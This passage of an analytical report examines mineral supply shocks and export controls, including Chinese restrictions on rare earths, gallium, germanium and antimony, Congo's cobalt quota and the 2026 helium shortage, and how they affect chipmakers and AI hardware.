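New mines did worse than the manufacturers. Molycorp acquired the Mountain Pass mine in California before the price spike and brought it back into production, but went bankrupt in 2015, the year China lifted its quotas. The Australian company Lynas began producing light rare earths at a plant in Malaysia in 2013, six years after the Malaysian government approved the plant. It survived with help from Japanese investors.

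Prices fell mainly because China relaxed its restrictions, according to Alfaro and colleagues, though foreign mines added some supply and innovation reduced demand. The market is hard for new producers because a restriction raises prices long enough to attract investors, but prices may collapse before a new mine has paid for itself. Some governments now guarantee prices to protect new producers from this risk.

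China's share of rare earth mining has since fallen from 98% to about 60%, but the country still dominates processing. Even the business that restarted the Mountain Pass mine had a Chinese mining company, Leshan Shenghe, as a non-voting minority shareholder. The 2010 shock led to more mines outside China and to products that use less rare earth metal, but not to a second large refining industry.

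### Indonesia's nickel ore ban

Indonesia drew nickel refining away from other countries by banning exports of raw ore, so companies that wanted the ore had to process it there. Indonesia is now the largest nickel refiner, and the IEA reports that it supplied almost all the growth in the world's refined nickel between 2023 and 2025.

Chinese companies adjusted to the ban by building refineries in Indonesia, at least one of them in under two years. The ban brought Indonesia factories and jobs, but Chinese-owned firms control most of the refining.

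The ban also had a drawback for Indonesia. It made nickel cheaper there, which allowed smaller, less efficient firms to enter the steel-using industries, according to a study by Kee and Xie that Alfaro and colleagues summarise.

A country with rare earth ore could try the same policy, but it would probably need Chinese expertise too. China let its companies take nickel technology to Indonesia, but in 2025 it moved to keep its rare earth technology and skilled workers at home.

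### Congo's cobalt ban and quota

Cobalt is unusual because China, its largest refiner, depends on another country's mines. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, according to *Securing Energy Abundance* (Lanning, Johnson and van Hove, 2026). In 2025 the Congolese government banned cobalt exports and later replaced the ban with a quota. These restrictions reduced the supply of cobalt to China's refineries. Cobalt prices rose by about 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, and the IEA attributes most of the increase to the restrictions.

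Because of the quota, the IEA now expects cobalt supply to fall short of demand over the next decade, which it did not expect before. The Congolese government could remove much of that gap by raising the quota, without any new mines.

Battery makers can avoid cobalt by using lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain neither cobalt nor nickel. Manufacturers were already moving towards these batteries before the 2025 restrictions because they are cheaper, and the doubled cobalt price gives manufacturers another reason to continue. The IEA lists changing battery chemistry among the reasons companies invested less in battery metals in 2025.

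Carmakers that keep using cobalt can absorb the higher price. The IEA estimates that if all battery materials tripled in price, electric cars and storage systems would cost about 5% more. Data centre operators, who use batteries for backup power, can similarly absorb higher prices or choose cobalt-free batteries.

### Helium after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Of the four shocks, the helium shock bears most directly on AI hardware, because chip factories cannot run without helium, which they use mainly to cool chips during manufacturing. 财联社's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, quotes Surya Iyer, the president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, as saying that 40 to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan says that neon is a possible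 substitute but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in early 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and its strikes damaged Qatari infrastructure (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Most helium is a by-product of natural gas, so Qatar's helium output fell when its gas plants stopped. Qatar has said its main gas complex needs at least three years to recover fully.

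Helium usually sells under contract for $350 to $750 per thousand cubic feet. Pyziur and Sawoski (2026) reported at the start of April that prices had doubled. By October the spot price, paid by buyers without a long-term contract, had tripled since the war began, and helium was trading at $600 to $1,200. Increases for regular customers could be smaller. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average rise of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

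Chipmakers can afford such increases. Pyziur and Sawoski put world helium use in 2025 at about 182 million cubic metres, which would cost between $2.2 billion and $4.8 billion at normal contract prices. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had revenue of $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

Other governments made the shortage worse for importers by restricting exports to protect their own users. Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China followed with a temporary ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The United States had less backup supply than before because it finished selling its national helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024.

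Taiwan looked especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Pyziur and Sawoski give a lower figure for Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, at up to 50% of their requirements. The figures measure different things, since imports also serve other users and chip factories recycle some of their gas.

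American suppliers filled much of the gap. By mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026). American helium exports had risen 70% by October, Cailian Press (财联社) reports, and some suppliers were drawing on gas stored underground.

### Did chipmakers lose any output?

As of early November 2026, no public evidence shows that the helium shortage reduced chip output. TSMC said in April that it had a safety stock and several suppliers in different regions (AFP, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). After ten weeks of war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, 2026).

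Recycling helps explain why. Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. A stock of new gas therefore lasts five to ten times as long as it would without recycling. Intel and Micron buy most of their helium from American sources. GlobalFoundries, another large chipmaker, said after the first quarter that it expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

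Evidence from later in the year is more useful, because stocks could have hidden a shortage in the spring. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said that its factories ran at a higher share of capacity in the second quarter than in the first, and that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. Its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion exceeded the top of its forecast, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its October earnings call. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant, although one of Polar's three suppliers had restricted its allocation.

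Some accounts suggest otherwise. The IEA mentions "impacts on semiconductor manufacturing" but does not say what they were. Heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* reports an effect on chip production in its headline, but the article itself describes an effect on supply chains. Neither source gives a figure for lost chips.

Revenue is an imperfect measure because higher chip prices can hide lower output. A small factory could also have cut production unnoticed. AI chips would probably be among the last affected. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* argues that the greater danger is a gradual shift of scarce factory capacity towards the most profitable chips. Makers of cars and cheap electronics would then run short of chips before AI companies.

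### Sulphur, acid and aluminium

The closure also raised the cost of refining metals far from the Gulf. The Middle East produces about a quarter of the world's sulphur, and half of seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Refiners use sulphuric acid, made from sulphur, to dissolve copper, nickel and cobalt out of ore and to process rare earths.

China curbed exports of sulphuric acid in May 2026 in response to the sulphur shortage, according to the IEA. Acid prices surged, and acid overtook energy as the largest production cost for some minerals. The IEA describes higher costs but does not estimate how much metal production was lost, if any. Indonesia's newer nickel plants are likely to be among the most exposed because they dissolve their ore in acid. A country that owns both the ore and the refinery can therefore still depend on a distant shipping route.

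Aluminium was affected more directly. The Middle East makes about 8% of the world's supply, and several smelters there cut production. Before the war, the region provided just under 20% of the aluminium used in the United States. This matters for data centres and power grids because aluminium is the main substitute for copper, which was already at record prices.

### The four shocks side by side

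| Material | Restriction | Price | Main adjustment | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Chinese export quotas and tariffs, 2010 to 2015 | Rose to 10 to 45 times the earlier level | Manufacturers used less | Prices peaked after about a year; Lynas's plant opened in 2013 |
| Nickel | Indonesian ban on ore exports | Fell inside Indonesia | Chinese firms built refineries in Indonesia | Under two years to build one plant |
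| Cobalt | Congolese export ban, then quota, from 2025 | Rose about 130% | Battery makers kept moving to cobalt-free designs | Still under way |
| Helium | War cut off about 30% of supply in 2026 | Spot price tripled | Chipmakers recycled, used stocks and bought American gas | About four months for the US to become East Asia's main source |

Chipmakers coped with the helium shortage partly because about 70% of the world's supply was still available, and they could outbid other users for it. The United States and Canada together produced 46% of the world's helium in 2025. Gallium buyers could not do the same if China stopped all exports, because almost nobody else produces the metal.

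The war also cut off Qatar's customers regardless of what they made. A government that wanted to hurt AI companies could wait until stocks were low and forbid other buyers to resell the material. The helium episode doesn't show how chipmakers would cope with such a targeted cutoff.

The evidence from 2010 probably overstates how adaptable robot makers are. In Alfaro and colleagues' data, the storage battery industry used the most rare earths. It needed lanthanum for nickel-metal hydride batteries, which manufacturers could replace with lithium-ion ones. Robot joints need dysprosium, which the same study ranks among the hardest rare earths to replace. Buyers in 2010 could also still get rare earths if they paid enough, and many expected to need only small amounts, while a company planning to build millions of robots would need far more.

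Nickel and cobalt are weaker guides to AI hardware. Nvidia's A100 card contains very little nickel, and data centres can do without cobalt batteries. It is also unclear how much Indonesia's ban achieved by itself, because Chinese firms might have built some of the refineries anyway to be near the ore. Cobalt prices have been high for little more than a year, so it is too early to know whether Congo's quota will lead to new mines elsewhere or cause customers to switch to other batteries.

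## China's controls on gallium, germanium and antimony since 2023

China's controls on gallium, germanium and antimony were deliberate, unlike the helium shortage that hit chipmakers by accident. The earliest controls followed American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. China's controls are the closest real case to a government withholding metals to hurt a rival's chip industry.

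### What the three metals do

Electronics makers use gallium mostly in compounds. Gallium arsenide goes into radio chips and lasers, and gallium nitride is used in radar and the switches inside power converters. S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026) estimates that semiconductors took 61% of the roughly 1,000 tonnes of gallium the world used in 2025. Another 36% went into magnets, where gallium can replace some of the heavy rare earths.

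AI data centres are starting to use more gallium in their power converters. Electricity arrives from the grid at thousands of volts, but a processor runs on about one. Converters lower the voltage in several steps by switching the current on and off quickly, and each step loses some energy as heat. Gallium nitride switches are faster than silicon ones and waste less energy, so the converters can be smaller. Smaller converters are useful when racks draw more power in the same space, and Nvidia's proposed 800-volt distribution would require a larger voltage drop close to the processors. Silicon converters still work, but they are bulkier or less efficient.

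Fibre makers add germanium compounds to the glass core of optical fibre to keep the light inside. Other manufacturers shape germanium metal into lenses for infrared sensors, and some chip factories use germane, a gas containing germanium. Antimony matters less to AI. It goes into lead-acid batteries, ammunition and the flame retardants in cables and circuit boards. But countries trade it by the thousand tonnes, so rerouted shipments are easier to see.

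### Licences, a ban and a suspension

On 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. The rule named no country, but *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) found from Chinese customs records that in practice it worked as a ban on exports to the United States and the Netherlands. Exports of both metals to the two countries stopped when the rule took effect and did not resume. The Netherlands, home of the chip machine maker ASML, had joined the American controls that March and had been the main buyer of China's raw gallium. China added antimony to the licensing system in September 2024.

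The United States tightened its chip controls again on 2 December 2024. The next day, China banned sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also said it would, in principle, refuse all exports of dual-use gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it banned resale there through other countries.

China suspended the general ban for a year in November 2025, after a trade truce between the two presidents. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes.

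The two governments described the suspension differently. The White House said China would issue general licences that would in effect remove every control it had imposed since 2023. China's notice lifted only the general ban of December 2024 and did not mention the licensing rule, so exporters still had to apply for licences.

### Exports stayed low after the suspension

The table gives Wachtmeister's comparison of average monthly exports to all countries before and after each control, through October 2025. It leaves out the first few months of each control, when trade was erratic. The price column shows the largest rise in Europe.

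| Material | Change in China's exports | Peak price rise in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought (raw metal) | −66% | 365% |
| Gallium, wrought (worked metal) | −4% | No figure |
| Germanium, wrought | −60% | 400% |
| Antimony, unwrought | −94% | 437% |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | No figure |

China's raw gallium exports fell a further 94% from 2024 to 2025, according to Hart and Funaiole's May 2026 CSIS analysis, *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Tolcin reports that China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18.8 tonnes in the same months of 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025.

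China's monthly gallium exports have swung widely since the controls began, from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The October exports were probably mostly worked metal, since Wachtmeister found almost no raw exports that year. In May 2026 China exported six tonnes, all to Japan. This ended a four-month halt in sales to Japan that followed a dispute over Taiwan, but germanium sales there remained on hold, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026).

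For a year, the suspension barely helped American buyers. Chinese customs data show no gallium metal exports to the United States since June 2023. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that China approved a shipment of less than one tonne around November 2026.

Hart and Funaiole offer several possible reasons for the delay, including a backlog of applications, worry about military use, and a wish to favour Chinese chipmakers or gain bargaining power. A backlog alone doesn't explain the delay well, because AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States. The halt in sales to Japan also looks political.

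### The price gap

The IEA found that in spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The gallium gap had widened by August, when S&P Global put the price at around $2,100 a kilogram outside China and about $300 inside it. Chinese electronics makers therefore gained a cost advantage, although a small one for products that contain little gallium.

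Antimony's price moved differently from gallium's. In Europe it rose from about $23 a kilogram in August 2024 to $63 in mid-2025, then fell to about $27 after the suspension, according to S&P Global's *Antimony Market Report* (2026). The same notice suspended the ban on both metals, so it cannot explain the difference. China mined only about 36% of the world's antimony in 2025, according to estimates in Klochko's *Antimony* (2026), and buyers could turn to mines elsewhere. China's share of germanium supply is between its shares of antimony and gallium, with estimates ranging from 69% to 92%.

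### Rerouting through third countries

American imports of most of these materials rose during the ban. The table uses USGS estimates, and the ban covered nearly all of 2025.

| American imports (tonnes) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 11 | 25 |
| Germanium metal | 21 | 7 |
| Germanium dioxide | 11 | 17 |
| Antimony oxide | 24,000 | 39,000 |

Some of the antimony oxides that the United States imported from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025 were probably Chinese. *How US buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (Parodi, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) put these imports at 3,834 tonnes, close to or above the total for the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony and each has a single smelter, but both had become top-three buyers of Chinese antimony. A Thai subsidiary of one Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of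 antimony products to the United States between December 2024 and May 2025, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The shipping records don't show where the raw material came from.

Rerouting cannot explain the whole increase in antimony imports, however. At the pace of those five months, Thailand and Mexico would have supplied about 9,200 tonnes in a year, but American oxide imports rose by 15,000 tonnes, so other suppliers must have sold more too.

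Gallium is easier to hide because buyers need so little. Levi Parker, who runs the American firm Gallant Metals, told Parodi and colleagues that he was getting about 200 kilograms a month out of China. That would be 2.4 tonnes a year, or about an eighth of American gallium consumption. He said his agents bought it from producers, and a shipping company relabelled it as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent it through another Asian country. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger packages would attract inspectors.

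China launched a campaign against such smuggling in May 2025, with prison terms of more than five years for serious cases. Its raw gallium exports to all countries were also close to zero that year. Whether or not China intended it, this left less metal abroad to reroute. It also hurt buyers in countries that the ban did not name.

Even then, American gallium imports more than doubled. Most of the metal came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, where plants recover gallium from chipmaking waste. Hart and Funaiole warn that companies moving metal between their own plants can inflate import figures. According to Schnebele, reported consumption rose only from 18.7 to 19 tonnes and consumers' stocks stayed flat, so the extra imports do not seem to have gone into products. Traders or other firms outside the USGS survey may have been hoarding the metal.

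### Did the controls delay any AI hardware?

As of early December 2026, no public report names a chip, server or data centre project delayed by a lack of gallium, germanium or antimony, though a small electronics firm could have lost orders without announcing it. The clearest harm was in defence, where American and European arms makers complained that an antimony shortage had slowed military supply chains (S&P Global, 2025). Neo Performance Materials, the main North American gallium supplier, said a shortage of scrap was holding back its growth.

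The small quantities involved help explain why AI companies coped. The United States consumes about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, and users there held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. A buyer that needs a few hundred kilograms can cover a shortfall with recycled metal, a trader's stock or metal shipped under a false label.

Cost was not an obstacle either, because gallium would make up only about 0.03% of the cost of a data centre even at the August 2026 price.

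The ban also missed much of the supply chain, because companies make many AI chips and servers in Asia. AXT could still send wafers to customers there, and China's exports of worked gallium barely fell. Fibre makers had some protection because they use germanium dioxide and tetrachloride, and Canada has long been a major source of dioxide for the United States. American imports of germanium metal, which lens makers use, fell by two-thirds in 2025, while dioxide imports rose. Tolcin attributes that rise mainly to buyers stocking up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods.

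A complete cutoff would remove most of these workarounds. Asian and European factories would lose their permits along with American ones, and no new Chinese metal would reach resellers. Recycling would also shrink, because almost all recycled gallium comes from waste produced in cutting and polishing wafers, and factories would be making fewer wafers. Newly produced gallium from other countries would replace very little of the loss. The near-halt in raw gallium exports in 2025 was at most a partial test of a cutoff, because trade in worked metal, wafers and finished components continued, and buyers had had more than a year since the first licensing rule to build stocks.

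### New gallium and germanium plants

High prices have attracted new producers. Nearly all of them plan to add recovery equipment to existing alumina refineries and zinc smelters, so they don't have to wait for new mines. S&P Global calculates that if every such plant outside China recovered its gallium, supply could be more than three times the world's current output.

One of the largest gallium projects, at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Australia, is due to start production in late 2026 and is planned to produce 100 tonnes a year. The Greek company Metlen plans to start producing gallium at its alumina refinery in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028. A plant at Arvida in Canada is due to begin with a four-tonne pilot in 2027 and expand to 40 tonnes by 2029. The American government has put $150 million into gallium recovery at the Gramercy alumina refinery in Louisiana. Zinc smelters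 can also yield gallium and germanium. Canada has committed up to C$281.7 million to an expansion of Teck's zinc smelter at Trail that would produce both metals and antimony.

The next table compares S&P Global's forecasts of capacity with demand. The germanium figures come from 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. The gallium figures also exclude Russia.

| Outside China (tonnes a year) | End of 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
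|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium supply | 20 | 280 | 386 |
| Gallium demand | 698 | 895 | 1,115 |
| Germanium supply | 31 | No figure | 126 |
| Germanium demand | 208 | No figure | About 260 |

The gallium shortfall is less severe for chipmakers than the forecasts suggest. S&P Global counts the gallium in finished products where people use them, so a Chinese magnet in a German car adds to demand outside China even though no German factory bought the metal. Plants outside China can purify only about 250 tonnes of gallium a year to chip grade, and if the projects open on time, they could supply more raw gallium than that by 2028. New germanium refineries, by contrast, would cover only about 48% of demand even in 2030.

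China also restricts exports of the special resins that plants use to extract gallium from refinery liquor, which could delay the gallium projects because China makes the cheapest ones. A fall in prices is a bigger risk. S&P Global estimates that new plants need $620 to $700 a kilogram to repay their investors, and $420 to $460 to keep running once built. Both ranges are far below the 2026 price outside China but above the price inside it. If China allowed exports freely again, the new producers could face a price collapse like the one that preceded Molycorp's bankruptcy.

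Long contracts would protect gallium producers, but Metlen's chairman told the Financial Times that European customers have been reluctant to sign them, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). An unnamed American technology company has agreed to buy roughly 12 tonnes a year, about a quarter of Metlen's planned output.

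## China's rare earth controls of 2025 and 2026

China's controls on rare earths shut car plants within two months, while its controls on gallium have not visibly stopped a factory. The rare earth controls came in two rounds. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain some of them, and that requirement is still in force. In October 2025 it announced much wider rules, which mention advanced chips and AI, but it suspended them a month later.

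### How the April licensing works

On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced steep new tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published the first list of rare earths that need an export licence. It names seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers each of them as a metal, an oxide and a compound. It also covers sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films on a wafer. NdFeB magnets need a licence if they contain dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list.

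The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but some of the information has to come from the foreign customer. In *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO lists the documents that Chinese regulations require: identity papers for the exporter's managers, the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and a certificate stating who will use the goods and for what. An exporter with a good compliance record and regular customers can apply for a general licence instead of one for each sale. The ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to review an application.

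Exporters must also declare at customs whether their goods are on the list. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the shipment while they investigate. This can delay magnets that need no licence, because a magnet with a little dysprosium looks the same as one without.

### How long it took for factories to stop

China exported 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024, according to the IEA, or about 4,800 tonnes a month. Chinese customs recorded only 2,626 tonnes in April 2025 and 1,238 in May. Exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June, when Chinese and American negotiators agreed to speed up licences, and to 5,577 in July. The shortfall from April to June was about 7,400 tonnes, less than seven weeks of normal trade. Exporters made up most of it later, so total exports in 2025 were only about 2% lower than in 2024.

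Even this short gap closed factories. Ford shut its Chicago plant, which makes the Explorer, for a week in May. Suzuki stopped building most versions of its Swift in Japan on 26 May. In early June the European car suppliers' association, CLEPA, said several production lines and plants in Europe had shut down. It said China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications suppliers had filed since April.

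The first well-known stoppages therefore came roughly four to eight weeks after the rule took effect, before the ministry had to answer even applications filed on the first day. The rule could thus close a plant without China refusing any licences. Neither the Explorer nor the Swift is an electric car, but petrol cars also have small magnets in their power steering, pumps, sensors and loudspeakers, and a plant cannot finish a car that lacks one of these parts.

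On 22 April, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, Elon Musk told investors that the magnet controls had affected Tesla's Optimus robot. He said Tesla was seeking a licence and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. Tesla was making few robots at the time, so a delay of some weeks probably had little effect on its output, but the same delay would affect a company in full production much more. Chinese robot makers had an advantage because they could buy magnets at home without a licence.

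### Why gallium controls did less damage

China gave gallium buyers four weeks' notice of its 2023 controls, which allowed them to stock up, but its April 2025 rare earth rule took effect on the day it was published. China also kept approving gallium products for many customers in Asia and Europe, while delays in magnet licences affected carmakers on several continents at once.

Magnets were also harder to replace than gallium because manufacturers needed much larger quantities. A factory that builds 1,000 electric cars a day needs about 1.4 tonnes of magnets daily. The American dealer who smuggled 200 kilograms of gallium a month could help supply chip firms, but the same weight of magnets would equip only about 140 cars.

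Magnets are also less interchangeable than metal. A gallium refiner can melt and purify metal from almost any source, but a motor maker orders magnets in a particular shape and grade and has to test any replacement before using it in a car's steering. A trader's stock of other magnets is therefore of little use in an emergency.

Some of the difference came from how China applied the two sets of controls, not from the metals themselves. Chipmakers might also have run short if China had delayed every gallium licence, including those for wafers and worked metal.

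### The price gap for dysprosium and terbium

Trade recovered in the summer of 2025, but prices outside China did not return to the Chinese level. European prices for the controlled rare earths were up to six times Chinese prices that year, according to the IEA. In the spring of 2026, dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

The price gap matters little to a robot maker, because rare earths are a small part of a robot's cost, but it matters more to a magnet maker outside China. A kilogram of magnets for a hot-running car motor, with 5% dysprosium, contains about $14 of dysprosium oxide at the average 2025 price and about $70 at five times that price. A Chinese competitor can therefore sell the finished magnet for much less.

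Magnet makers responded partly by replacing dysprosium and terbium with holmium, another heavy rare earth. Holmium was not on the April list, but China put it on the next one.

### The October rules

On 9 October 2025 China issued six notices. One covered industrial diamonds, and another covered batteries and graphite. The other four would have extended the rare earth controls to more elements, to processing equipment, to technology, and to goods made in other countries.

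The five added elements were holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. The erbium entry in MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 57 号* (2025) includes material for optical fibre. Network operators use fibre containing erbium to amplify signals on long cables, including those between data centres. The same notice lists magnets that contain holmium, so magnet makers could no longer have used holmium to get around the April rule.

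The technology notice covered mining, separation, metal making, magnet making and recycling, as well as the maintenance and repair of production lines. A magnet plant in Europe with Chinese furnaces could therefore have had to wait for Beijing's permission to get them repaired. According to ChemRadar, a chemical regulation service, a Chinese firm would also have needed a licence to export ordinary goods if it knew they would help a rare earth project abroad.

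Notice 61, on goods made outside China, was the widest of the six. The table lists its main conditions, taken from the translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For goods made with Chinese technology, the table uses JETRO's interpretation.

| Goods, user or purpose | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Listed foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths are 0.1% or more of the value | Licence needed |
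| Listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology | Licence needed, with no minimum share |
| Developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller | Case-by-case review |
| Developing or making memory chips with 256 or more layers | Case-by-case review |
| Production equipment, test equipment and materials for those chips | Case-by-case review |
| Research and development of AI with potential military uses | Case-by-case review |
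| Military users, and companies on China's control lists | Refusal in principle |
| Medical emergencies and disaster relief | No licence, but a report within 10 working days |

The listed goods are magnets with samarium, terbium or dysprosium, parts and modules that contain such magnets, sputtering targets, and some of the metals and oxides themselves. Finished chips are not on the list. The clause on chips and AI set out how officials should judge applications for the listed goods when the buyer wanted them for either purpose.

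Logic chips process data, and fewer nanometres generally means a more advanced generation. All leading AI processors are well below 14 nanometres. The memory threshold describes flash storage, which manufacturers build in hundreds of layers. The fast memory next to an AI processor is a much shorter stack of chips, so it probably falls outside that threshold. Its makers would still have needed ordinary licences for any listed goods.

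Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that these thresholds closely resemble those in American controls on chip sales to China. The 0.1% rule also has an American model, since the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods with American content. JETRO considers the 0.1% threshold extremely low. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the ministry justified the rules on security grounds, saying that foreign firms had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users since April.

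The notice does not define "AI with potential military uses". A general-purpose model that can write code or analyse images has such uses, so officials could have applied the clause to almost any leading AI company. But they would have had to find a listed product that the company needed, and AI developers buy servers and cloud computing, rarely magnets or targets directly.

### How Notice 61 would have affected a chip factory

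Suppose a Japanese company makes a yttrium sputtering target from Chinese metal and sells it to a factory in Taiwan that makes AI processors. A machine there bombards the target with charged atoms, which knock metal off it and onto the wafer as a thin film. The notice treats both Japan and Taiwan as foreign territory.

The Japanese company would have needed a licence from Beijing to ship the target, because the rare earth makes up most of the target and would almost certainly have exceeded 0.1% of its value. The company would have submitted documents in Chinese naming the factory and stating the target's purpose. Beijing would have reviewed the application case by case because the factory makes sub-14-nanometre chips. The company would also have had to declare to the factory that the target contained controlled Chinese material. The factory could then have used the target and exported its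 chips without a licence.

An equipment maker would have faced the same process for its motors. Chipmaking machines use strong magnets to move wafers quickly and position them precisely. A German supplier that built a motor with Chinese dysprosium might have needed a licence to sell it to a machine builder in the Netherlands. The Dutch company might have needed another licence to send the motor to Taiwan as a spare part.

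A product would have needed a licence if listed rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A kilogram of the magnets that Alden assumes for robots contains about $5 of dysprosium oxide at the average 2025 price. That is 0.25% of the value of a $2,000 motor, so the motor would have needed a licence. A complete chipmaking machine worth $200 million would have needed to contain $200,000 of listed rare earths, the amount in about 40 tonnes of such magnets, which is more than any machine plausibly contains. The rule would therefore have affected targets, motors and spare parts much more than finished machines.

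That calculation assumes the ministry would have used 2025 average prices and the value of the whole machine. At five times those prices, a motor containing a kilogram of magnets would need a licence if it were worth up to about $24,000. JETRO notes that the notice does not make clear how to calculate the 0.1% or how case-by-case review differs from ordinary review.

If China had refused these licences, machines already in the factory would have kept running. The factory would first have run short of targets, then of spare parts as motors wore out, while equipment makers would have struggled to build new machines. The quantities are small, so companies could have prepared by holding stocks or paying a high price for dysprosium from elsewhere. Even if China had approved every application, the documents submitted for case-by-case review would have shown it who supplies the world's most advanced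 chip factories.

China would have had difficulty enforcing the rule abroad. Its officials cannot inspect cargo in Rotterdam, but they could put violators on a control list and deny them further Chinese material. That threat would work best against companies with no other supplier.

Analysts told Caixin Global (2025) that they expected a significant impact on foreign chip and defence companies. A ministry spokesperson said the scope was limited and officials would make licensing easier, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). Neither view has been tested, because China suspended the parts of Notice 61 on foreign-made goods on 7 November 2025, before they were due to take effect on 1 December. Only the part on foreign companies' re-exports of Chinese-made goods took effect, and it was in force for about four weeks.

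### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The suspension was part of a trade truce in which Washington also made concessions. It covered all six October notices and was due to last until 10 November 2026, according to CIRS Group's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials, Including Rare Earths*. On 9 November, China extended it to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. That date had not changed by 1 December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Unless China extends the suspension again, the rule on foreign-made goods will take effect on 11 January.

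Under the April licensing rules, which stayed in force after the truce, exporters still need permission to ship dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and the other four elements, so China can slow shipments without announcing a new rule. Its magnet exports to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August 2026, down 20% from July and 13% from a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The fall came just before a meeting between the two presidents, but one month's figure is weak evidence of pressure because orders vary. 512 tonnes is still enough magnets for about 158,000 humanoid robots, ten times as many as the world built in 2025.

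### Japan's shortage in 2026

China has used licensing much more harshly against Japan. The restrictions followed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). China exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan from that November through May 2026, and very little yttrium from December onward, according to Chinese customs data reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest in June 2026.

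Japanese Finance Ministry figures show a similar collapse, as reported in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and 204 tonnes of yttrium, down 74%. No dysprosium arrived from China in January, February, May or June. That implies some arrived in March or April, although the Chinese data show none leaving. The two countries may classify products differently, or some metal may have travelled through a third country.

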